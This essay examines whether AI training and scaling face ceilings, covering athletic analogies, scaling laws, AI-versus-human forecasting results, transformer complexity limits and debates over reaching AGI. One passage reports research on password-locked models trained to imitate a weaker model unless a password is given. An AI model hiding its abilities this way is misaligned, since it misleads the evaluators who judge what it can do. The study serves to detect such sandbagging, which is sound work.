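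A stronger objection is that the effects of many variants may not add up. Longer legs may help a sprinter cover more ground with each step, but they are heavier to swing. Joyner similarly suggested that very high oxygen uptake might be incompatible with excellent economy. If such conflicts are common, a person with all 1,000 variants would be much slower than the sum of their effects would imply, and might not be healthy. Researchers have not identified enough of the variants to test this.

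Hsu and Denny can also both be right, because Denny's limits are for the best people the present population is likely to produce, while Hsu's is for the best body possible with human genes. Training can only bring people closer to the limit of the body they have, so reaching Hsu's limit would require selecting embryos or editing genes.

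## Do limits on human performance bound learned systems?

A model's design might limit what training can achieve, as a runner's body does. The task may also set a limit. If chance decides much of the outcome and skilled people already do about as well as anyone could, a machine has little room to do better. Developers could escape the first kind of limit, but not the second, by changing the design.

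### The argument from a fixed design

Written out in steps, the comparison with athletes runs as follows:

1. Training improves an athlete only within the range that the athlete's body allows.
2. A model's architecture (the size and arrangement of its network) limits training in the way a body does.
3. Training therefore improves a model only within the range that its architecture allows.

The conclusion holds for any single network. Forecasting the future of AI from it also requires assuming that developers will keep training the same network, which they rarely do for long.

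The comparison with a runner depends on which part of a learned system corresponds to the skeleton, which a runner keeps for life. The weights are more like the heart and muscles, because training changes them. The architecture and the number of parameters come closer to the skeleton, since developers usually fix both before a training run begins, but they can change both for the next model.

| In athletics | Closest counterpart in a learned system | Can the athlete change it? | Can the developer change it? |
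|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, muscles and technique | Weights | Yes, by training | Yes, by training |
| Height, limb length and genes | Architecture and number of parameters | No | Yes, in the next model |
| Amount of training a body can take | Training data and compute | Slightly | Yes, while supplies last |
| Shoes and pacemakers | Tools and test-time compute | Within the rules | Yes |

Learned systems can be scaled up greatly in a short time. OpenAI's GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which came out the year before.

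Part of the argument holds if the network stays the same. On Hoffmann's constants, a model of Chinchilla's size could never get its pretraining loss below 1.779, even with unlimited text, because the part of the loss due to its limited size would remain. A network ten times larger has a floor of 1.732. Performance under RL also levels off when the model and set of problems are fixed, at a level that depends on the training recipe.

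Some limits of a fixed network can be calculated without fitting curves to data. A network that stores 70 billion parameters as 16-bit numbers holds 140 gigabytes, so it can't memorise more random data than that. It also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can perform in sequence before it produces each token. Developers can work around both limits without changing the network. They can give the model a database to search and let it write out its reasoning, so that each token it writes adds another pass through the layers.

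The comparison with human bodies supports the claim that further training will eventually stop helping if size, architecture, data, training recipe and tools all stay the same. It gives no reason to expect progress across the field to stop there.

### Rocket cars and broken fuel tanks

Even a fixed design may perform far below its limit. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, illustrates this with a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building their own car might reason that, because these cars are so similar, theirs will soon match the fastest once it passes two miles an hour.

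That would be a mistake, because a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank. Its owner can repair it in an afternoon, since nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done. Turning a home-made car that goes two miles an hour into a rocket car would take more like two centuries.

Some people had argued that AI would cross the whole range of human ability in a moment, because the least and most able humans have almost identical brains. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, replied that the most able people may simply have a better example of the same brain design, for instance one with fewer harmful mutations.

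The distinction also applies to limits on performance, though she didn't use it that way. Differences between people show how much examples of one design can vary, but they are very little evidence of how good another design could be. A limit on human brains is therefore only weak evidence for or against a similar limit on neural networks.

A reader objected that computers might quickly become better examples of a design that already exists. Grace doubted this because she thought it would be strange for a field that had received so much effort to have a good design but only broken, easily repaired examples of it.

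Machine learning has since produced some similar cases, in which an apparent limit seems to have come from a fixable fault. Gopher's developers trained it on too little text, and Chinchilla outperformed it with about the same compute. Using more precise numbers in a single layer was enough to correct the rounding error that had lowered the estimated RL ceiling.

### Does the best human show where the limit is?

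A simpler form of the argument ignores the design and infers the best possible performance directly from the best human performance. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project forecasters who expect very fast progress, compares this inference to learning that the fastest person runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must also be the speed of light.

One argument against such a bound is that there is no single human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. People often mistake the current champion for the limit of human potential until someone better appears. Tools and methods also improve, so a new champion can do better than the last one without having more talent. And evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts of world events, so it would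 be a coincidence if humans had reached the best possible accuracy.

The comparison between a runner and light shows that the human record alone is not evidence of a limit. But it may exaggerate how much room there is for improvement on other tasks. Light is about 27 million times faster than a runner, and no one has shown a similar gap between human performance and the best possible performance in forecasting or medicine. On some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, a careful person already performs as well as any machine could.

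Someone who believes performance has a ceiling can also accept that records will keep improving but argue that the gains will shrink. Suppose the best performance is 10 units below a limit and each new record halves the remaining distance. The record improves by 5 units, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on indefinitely, but the total gain never exceeds 10. A long series of broken records therefore shows only that the limit is above the latest record, not how far above.

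The AI Futures Project partly concedes this for forecasting. It thinks there is probably some room for improvement but that "it may not be very much", and it finds a maximum close to human performance more plausible there than in energy generation. The disagreement therefore has to be settled task by task, based on how close people already are to each task's limit.

### The argument from chance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In outline:

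1. On some tasks, most of the error that skilled people still make is irreducible, because it comes from chance.
2. Forecasting geopolitical events is one of these tasks, and so is persuading people to act against their own self-interest.
3. AI will therefore not do much better than skilled people at either.

Unlike the comparison with bodies, this argument doesn't depend on how developers build their models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, where human limitations are severe and chance plays no part, but they think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

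The first premise is certainly true of forecasting, and a standard measure, the Brier score, shows how it works. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could find out, an event has a probability *q*. The expected score for a forecast of *p* is

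*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect forecaster. The other term, the penalty for misjudging the probability, is proportional to the square of the mistake, so halving the mistake removes three quarters of the penalty and leaves only a quarter to gain.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares two forecasters with a different measure, the head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, this is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. The next table applies both measures to events with a true probability of 70%.

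| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Average lead of a perfect forecaster, in head-to-head points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 8.2 |
| 60% | 0.2200 | 2.2 |
| 65% | 0.2125 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.2100 | 0 |

If skilled people are typically within ten percentage points of the true probability, then on questions like these even a perfect forecaster would beat them by only about two points. This is the strongest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because learned systems could improve for years without gaining a meaningful lead over skilled people.

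The calculation takes the available information as given, however, and a better-informed forecaster has a different *q*. Suppose more research would separate the 70% events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 50%. The irreducible error would fall from 0.21 to 0.17, and someone who did this research would score about 10 points better than someone who correctly says 70% every time. Learning more about a question can therefore improve a forecaster's score much more than judging the same facts slightly better.

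AI has an advantage in speed. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A human team could have found the same facts with enough time, but people can't spend a week on every question.

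### Are people near the limit of forecasting?

The claim that skilled people are already near the limit is much harder to check, because a score doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions from prediction markets in spring 2026, and the best AI had about 0.059. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and Good Judgment sells their forecasts. A forecaster who correctly gave every event a 4% chance would expect a score of 0.038. Nobody could improve on that if the events really were that uncertain, but much of the 0.038 was avoidable if further research could have shown which few events would happen.

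The history of forecasting suggests that earlier experts were not near the limit. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The AI Futures Project argues that someone looking for the human limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, in 2010 individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without automated tools. Each choice would have been too low. But we would see the same history if people had been approaching a limit all along.

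Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* rates forecasting ability on a scale that puts an average person at 0, the combined judgement of a crowd at 25, the best AI forecasting system at 30 and professional superforecasters at 35, though some of these values are guesses. The scale resembles a chess rating, which ranks players against one another and has no top value, so it can't show how far forecasting could improve beyond the level of superforecasters.

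The remaining test is whether AI systems stop improving relative to people once they match human performance. By 2026 they had come close enough for this test to begin.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Most of the leading systems are language models inside a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a long research process with prompts, searches and other tools. The top system in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

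ForecastBench generates its dataset questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict, and takes its market questions from prediction platforms. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May. By July, Cassi's system had become the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

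On the main leaderboard, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. For Cassi, this means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in that direction 41% of the time. These results don't prove equality, because a real but modest difference could easily give the same values. The institute describes them as more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

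The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the difference between the questions they answered and later ones. It warns that this adjustment gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions and shows results after about ten days. Good Judgment had reason to distrust this board because four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but three of them had fallen below by April as more questions resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute replies that its own analysis found the early rankings robust.

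A more serious problem is that entrants can see the market price for each market question. A price of 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a forecast of about 70%, and it combines the judgement of many traders. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or just process market prices. A system that copies a good crowd's forecasts can match skilled people on these questions without showing that it could surpass them.

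On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. In this seasonal forecasting tournament, which has hundreds of entrants, people and AI systems answer the same current questions, such as whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres. AI systems also took second and fifth place, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times.

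These placings are hard to interpret because many entrants answer only some of the questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot run by Metaculus ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group. Beating hundreds of entrants may therefore mean beating a few dozen serious ones. The Cup also ranks individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster who works with Preseen calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions, even though he sides with the AI systems.

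Some companies and developers have made money by betting against the market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and the company FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. Copying market prices can't explain how a bettor reliably beats the market. But the most successful traders get the most publicity, and a fast program can also profit by reacting to news before others do, without unusual insight into the future.

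### The closest test

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments between AI systems and a team of ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros. Its design most closely matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because it compares AI with a team of trained people on the same questions.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus, which ran 62 of the bots, formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

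The table shows the bot team's head-to-head score in each tournament, where a negative number means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 |

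*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros finished 0.26 points ahead per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row follows from those two numbers. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in 93.5% of such tournaments.

On the logarithmic scale, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome, on a geometric average, about 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. So the bots went from clearly worse to roughly equal in about a year. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance.

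In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on the 21 questions that asked for a number and lost by 2.5 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions, though these groups are small. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten, probably because the weak bots pulled the combined forecast away from the good bots' forecasts.

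### Has the forecasting prediction failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. As worded, that prediction still stood in December 2026, because a tie doesn't contradict it. AI and people were level overall on ForecastBench, and the professionals were still slightly ahead in FutureEval. AI did win the Metaculus Cup, but that was one tournament among individuals.

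The prediction is about geopolitical events, but most of the questions were about other subjects. FutureEval's spring questions covered 17 categories, including sport, space and cryptocurrencies, and one was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. If the 99 shared questions were spread evenly, each category would have about six, far too few to assess geopolitics separately. Good Judgment makes a similar complaint about ForecastBench, whose market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

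Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but that it is still unclear whether it does so on conditional questions, such as how an election victory by one party would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts there thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, so results on traditional questions may overstate how useful the systems are to them.

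Still, the fact that the prediction has held is weak evidence for the ceiling it assumes. If people are near the limit, AI systems should catch up with them and level off at about the same accuracy. If people are far from it, AI systems should catch up and then surpass them. Either way, the result should be near zero around the time AI systems catch up, which is what FutureEval found in 2026.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could outperform its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. The median superforecaster in a survey that month expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. A clear and growing lead for AI on geopolitical questions would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

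A long tie between the bots and the human team would be harder to interpret. Top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so better AI may also improve the human team. The two teams could then stay level even if both were improving quickly, with no sign of a limit. To avoid this, Metaculus would have to compare the bots with people who use only the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

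Small leads are also difficult to detect. If scores varied as much as in the spring tournament, a bot team with a true lead of two points would need about 650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A tournament with 99 questions would usually fail to detect that lead. Two points is about the most that a perfect forecaster could gain over people who are ten percentage points off on a 70% question. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reasonably say that such a lead isn't meaningful, since the prediction doesn't specify how large a meaningful lead must be.

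### Can AI persuade better than people?

The idea of irreducible error gives less support to the prediction about persuasion. In forecasting, that error is the uncertainty that remains once all the available facts are known. For persuasion, the nearest equivalent would be the share of people who would remain unpersuaded whatever they heard. There is no formula for that share, and the results of the best human persuaders show only that it is no larger than the share they failed to persuade. The AI Futures Project asks whether someone who had only ever seen their native village could have predicted people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

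The prediction is hard to test as worded, because it covers only persuading people to act *against their own self-interest*. If an AI system raised more money for charity than any person could, that would not clearly refute the prediction, because donors give up money but may care about the cause and be glad to have helped. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but "now-falsified" is premature for at least the forecasting prediction.

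A direct test would need a clear measure of self-interest. For example, researchers could pay people for each correct answer in a quiz and have AI systems and trained persuaders try to talk them into wrong answers. Each time the persuasion worked, the participant would lose money and gain nothing.

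## Which claims about what training can achieve cannot yet be settled?

Nobody can yet settle the prediction about persuasion or many other claims about what training can or cannot achieve. The reasons vary. Researchers may lack the evidence, the wording may make a claim untestable, or the claim may be one that can be neither proved nor disproved within a given system of mathematics.

There isn't enough evidence to tell whether a model built with GPT-4's method could ever have solved half the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The test is clearly defined, and a developer could in principle find out by training a vastly larger model of the same kind. But developers have little reason to pay for that now that reasoning models solve nearly all the puzzles.

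The claim that language models can't generate new knowledge is usually stated too vaguely for any experiment to settle. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, calls this perhaps the last barrier he can think of that models may never cross. But he finds it hard to state formally, because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. He describes some of his own research this way, such as applying code-breaking techniques to language models. If such work counts as new knowledge, models may already produce some, but excluding it would mean that many published papers contain none. A testable version of the claim might be that no model will prove a conjecture that a panel of mathematicians had listed beforehand as open and important.

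Logicians use "undecidable" more strictly, for a statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. In 2019, Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem with this property. The standard axioms of mathematics don't determine whether any method can solve it, so neither more data nor clearer wording would settle the question.

### Why failures prove less than successes

A genuine success proves that a system can do a task, but failures show only that the methods tried didn't work. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems, and 78.7% when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Someone who had tried only the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

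Repeating a failed test helps only a little. After 300 independent failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only for the same prompt, tools and compute.

To study when a model's failure shows inability, researchers can hide an ability on purpose. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. So failure at a task is better evidence of inability if it persists after the model has been trained on examples of the task.

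Successes need checking too, because the model may have seen the answer in training or made a lucky guess, and one success doesn't show that the model is reliable.

A sceptic needs a theory of the limit to show that something is impossible. Physical laws explain why nobody can reach the moon by tower or hot-air balloon, but Carlini knows of no comparable law for language models. People instead propose limits that they expect models never to exceed. Chess models trained only on games by weaker players have exceeded one of these, that a model can't become more skilled than the people who produced its training data. They probably played better than any of those people because different players make different mistakes and the most common move is often a good one.

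The lack of an impossibility proof isn't evidence that something is possible. Carlini says that anyone who claims they can build a machine that outdoes people at everything has to show that they can, and can't just challenge others to prove them wrong.

### What can a fixed number of layers compute?

One well-developed theory holds that transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, are limited by their fixed number of layers. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "first and third" or "second and fifth". A person can follow the swaps one at a time, taking longer for a longer list. A transformer that has to answer immediately uses the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten million.

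Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of this kind, if it stores numbers with limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Roughly, these are the problems a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. Barrington showed in the 1980s that the cup problem is as hard as any problem in a class called NC<sup>1</sup>. Most computer scientists believe NC<sup>1</sup> is larger than TC<sup>0</sup>, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer that answers at once can solve the cup problem for lists of every length.

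Real lists have a limited length, though, and the cup problem has a shortcut. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 20 rounds are enough for a million swaps. A network with a hundred layers might therefore solve any cup problem it would be given in practice. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut, for example working out the output of a long circuit in which each component depends on the ones before it.

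Letting the model write out its reasoning removes much of the restriction, because the model can handle one swap per line. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that can write enough steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In experiments with small transformers, Li and colleagues found that written steps substantially improved accuracy on problems like the cup problem, especially for networks with few layers. A real model can hold only a limited number of tokens at once, but Carlini points out that an ordinary computer's memory is also finite, which rarely matters in practice.

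The result about written reasoning proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes that the model makes no mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its errors would complete 1,000 steps correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts.

### Does "no free lunch" rule out a general learner?

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen examples, on average, if every possible relationship between inputs and outputs is given equal weight. This may sound like a proof that no learning method can be good at everything, but the result depends on that equal weighting.

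Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible inputs, and each has a correct yes-or-no label. A learner has seen the labels for six of them. The other two can be labeled in four ways. If all four are equally likely, every method gets one of the two labels right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

But nearly all the relationships in this average have no pattern. Thirty yes-or-no answers give about a billion possible inputs, so describing an arbitrary relationship takes about a billion bits. Programs of up to a million bits can reproduce fewer than one in 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> of these relationships. Language, chess and physics have far more structure than a typical relationship in this average.

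The theorems prove that a learner needs assumptions that suit its data, such as a preference for simple patterns. They don't limit how well a learner with suitable assumptions can do. They also apply to human brains, so they can't show that machines will remain less capable than people.

### A learning problem that the axioms cannot decide

In the problem that Ben-David and colleagues studied, somebody draws numbers between 0 and 1 at random. Only finitely many numbers can come up, but the learner doesn't know which ones or how likely each is. After seeing a sample, the learner must name a finite set of numbers that contains nearly all the probability.

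The same problem is easy with positive whole numbers. The learner can look at 99 draws and answer with the set of every whole number up to the largest one drawn. The chance that a hundredth draw is larger than all the others is at most 1 in 100, so on average the set misses no more than 1% of the probability. This method fails for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below each one and the learner's answer has to be finite.

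Putting the numbers in a different order can fix the method, but only if there aren't too many of them. According to the continuum hypothesis, no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the hypothesis is true, a suitable order exists, and a learner can succeed by applying the method twice. But the standard axioms also allow there to be so many real numbers that no learner can succeed. Gödel and Cohen showed that these axioms can neither refute nor prove the continuum hypothesis. Ben-David's group proved that the axioms also can't prove or refute that this problem is learnable.

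The result does not limit real systems. A computer that stores each number in 64 bits can represent only finitely many numbers, so the learner can list them all. The learner in the proof can also be any mathematical rule, even one that no computer could carry out.

For the common task of sorting examples into two classes, a quantity called the VC dimension determines whether a limited number of examples is enough to learn from. Ben-David and colleagues showed that no similar quantity can do this for every kind of learning problem.

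### Can scaling alone reach general intelligence?

None of these theorems settles whether scaling alone could ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), the best-known dispute of this kind. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe a system that matches people at nearly all mental work.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argues that pure scaling, or adding "more and more data and GPUs", has failed. One of his main examples is Grok 3, which used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 but still made basic mistakes. But Kaplan's formula predicts that 15 times the compute lowers the loss by only about 13%. The scaling laws therefore predict a modest improvement, so seeing one doesn't show that scaling has stopped working.

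Marcus also offers a stronger kind of argument, a theory of the limit. He argues in *Breaking news* that neural networks can generalise within the space around their training examples but have great trouble beyond it. He concludes that there will never be enough data, because the world will always produce cases outside that space. If he is right, this limits a whole family of systems. However, Marcus accepts that networks generalise to some degree, and he gives no way to tell in advance which problems lie outside the space, so when a model solves an unfamiliar problem, a defender of the theory can always say that the problem was inside it.

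In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, in which each step reduces the work needed to make a computer do a new task. Programmable computers were an early step, and language models trained to follow instructions the latest. They think an unknown number of steps remain before AI can do any economically valuable job as well as any person.

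They also doubted that models could overcome a shortage of human text by learning from their own output. Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, had worked very well in Go, but they expected few other domains to allow it, though they named writing code as one that might. They added that AI researchers have always been terrible at predicting how far the current step would take them. This is a good reason to be uncertain, but it fits poorly with "virtually no chance", since researchers could underestimate the current step as easily as overestimate it.

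*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, arguing that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league of the video game StarCraft II. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. AlphaStar's skills also stayed fixed after training, while its opponents could study its weaknesses.

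The essay gives five reasons why scaling can't close this gap. Two are shortages of electricity and of data on skills such as psychotherapy. These shortages could stop developers from scaling, but they don't show what more scaling would achieve. Toby Ord calculates that scaling RL by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year, and the essay therefore calls further scaling of RL "physically impossible". That much electricity won't be available by 2032, but using it would break no law of physics, and better chips or methods would reduce the amount needed.

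The other three reasons are that, with current learning methods, systems learn poorly from video, adapt badly to change and generalise weakly. As evidence of weak generalisation, the essay says that language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field. The Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is a counterexample if it holds up. But a solution that took thousands of agents doesn't show that models can learn quickly from little data, so it wouldn't refute the essay's main argument. The essay also accepts that new ideas within deep learning could one day remove these weaknesses.

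### What does "scaling alone" include?

Who is right in this dispute depends largely on which changes count as scaling. *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI* points out that several recent advances did not come from extending the original scaling laws. Its examples are written-out reasoning, synthetic data for particular kinds of problem, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Marcus calls test-time compute "a new thing to try to scale".

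| What "scaling alone" allows | What would refute "it will never reach AGI" | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters, text and compute in pretraining, with direct answers | A much larger model of GPT-4's kind that reaches AGI | Developers have moved on, so the test may never happen |
| The same, plus more RL and test-time compute with present methods | A scaled-up version of a current reasoning model that reaches AGI | Performance is still rising, most clearly where programs can check the answers |
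| Any new method, as long as compute also grows | Any AGI that needs more compute than today's systems | No known theorem or physical law rules it out |

If scaling means only pretraining larger models on more text, the sceptics are probably right that it won't produce AGI. Scaling up base language models barely improved their scores on ARC-AGI-1, and text is getting scarce. But we can infer little about the future of AI from this, because developers no longer limit themselves to pretraining. If scaling also includes RL and longer reasoning, there is too little evidence to settle the question. A sceptic who counts every new method as scaling is close to claiming that AGI is impossible, and would need a much stronger theory than any of these writers offers.

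The definition of AGI also matters. A system that could do every existing job, but only after vast amounts of training for each one, would count as AGI under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition but not under the one in the "Frozen skills" essay.

Some apparent concessions don't settle the dispute either. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that researchers will find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on the networks before them. But someone can expect a better architecture and still think the present one would reach AGI, only more slowly.

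### Would a new paradigm take long to find?

Even if present methods can't reach AGI, it may not be far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander asks how large the missing advance must be. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and modern deep learning around 2010. By Lindy's law, the median wait from 2026 is nine years for another advance as large as the transformer and 16 years for one as large as deep learning.

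The same rule gives a 25% chance that the advance comes within a third of those times, or about three and five years. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to be enough for AGI give similar timelines. He also expects a new method to spread quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the chips.

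Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries shows how uncertain the rule's predictions are. It includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, and then nothing until 2010. Nine years later, in 1976, the rule would have predicted a median wait of nine more years. The actual wait was 34 years, and under the rule there was a 21% chance of waiting at least that long. Alexander expects faster progress this time because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously. But a 25% chance of a new paradigm doesn't imply a 25% chance of AGI, since the next paradigm may not be the one that AGI needs.

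Alexander also argues, independently of Lindy's law, that companies have little reason to risk money on new paradigms while language models keep improving. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, after which progress resumes where it stopped. The plateau on ARC-AGI-1 lasted much longer, about four years. But language models were improving in other ways during that time, so companies were under less pressure to find something new than they would be in a general stall.

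### How should people act on an unsettled claim?

Governments and companies often have to act before anyone can settle such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which further observation could supply. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled which. Stochastic uncertainty comes from how the future happens to unfold. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of starting within a decade mostly reflects this kind of uncertainty, which further observation is unlikely to resolve.

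Narayanan and Kapoor apply the distinction between epistemic and stochastic uncertainty to dangers from AI. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, and they include catastrophe from misaligned AI. The distinction also applies to limits on training. A large enough experiment could show whether a given method can produce a given ability, so that uncertainty is mostly epistemic. Uncertainty about whether investors will keep paying for such experiments is mostly stochastic.

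Narayanan and Kapoor don't think policy should rest on probability estimates of AI catastrophe, because there are neither similar past cases nor precise models to base them on. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that governments need a stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harm than for those based on harm that has already occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. For example, companies could screen synthetic biology orders more carefully, and security experts could use AI to look for weaknesses in hospital and power grid computers. Their AI as Normal Technology guide contrasts this approach with "the false comfort of prediction". Such measures are useful whether or not AI becomes much more capable, though they admit that the US government has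 been slow to invest in them.

The AI Futures Project objects that the two kinds of uncertainty differ only in degree. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Someone who knew the whole future would put the probability of a nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, and would do the same for an AI catastrophe.

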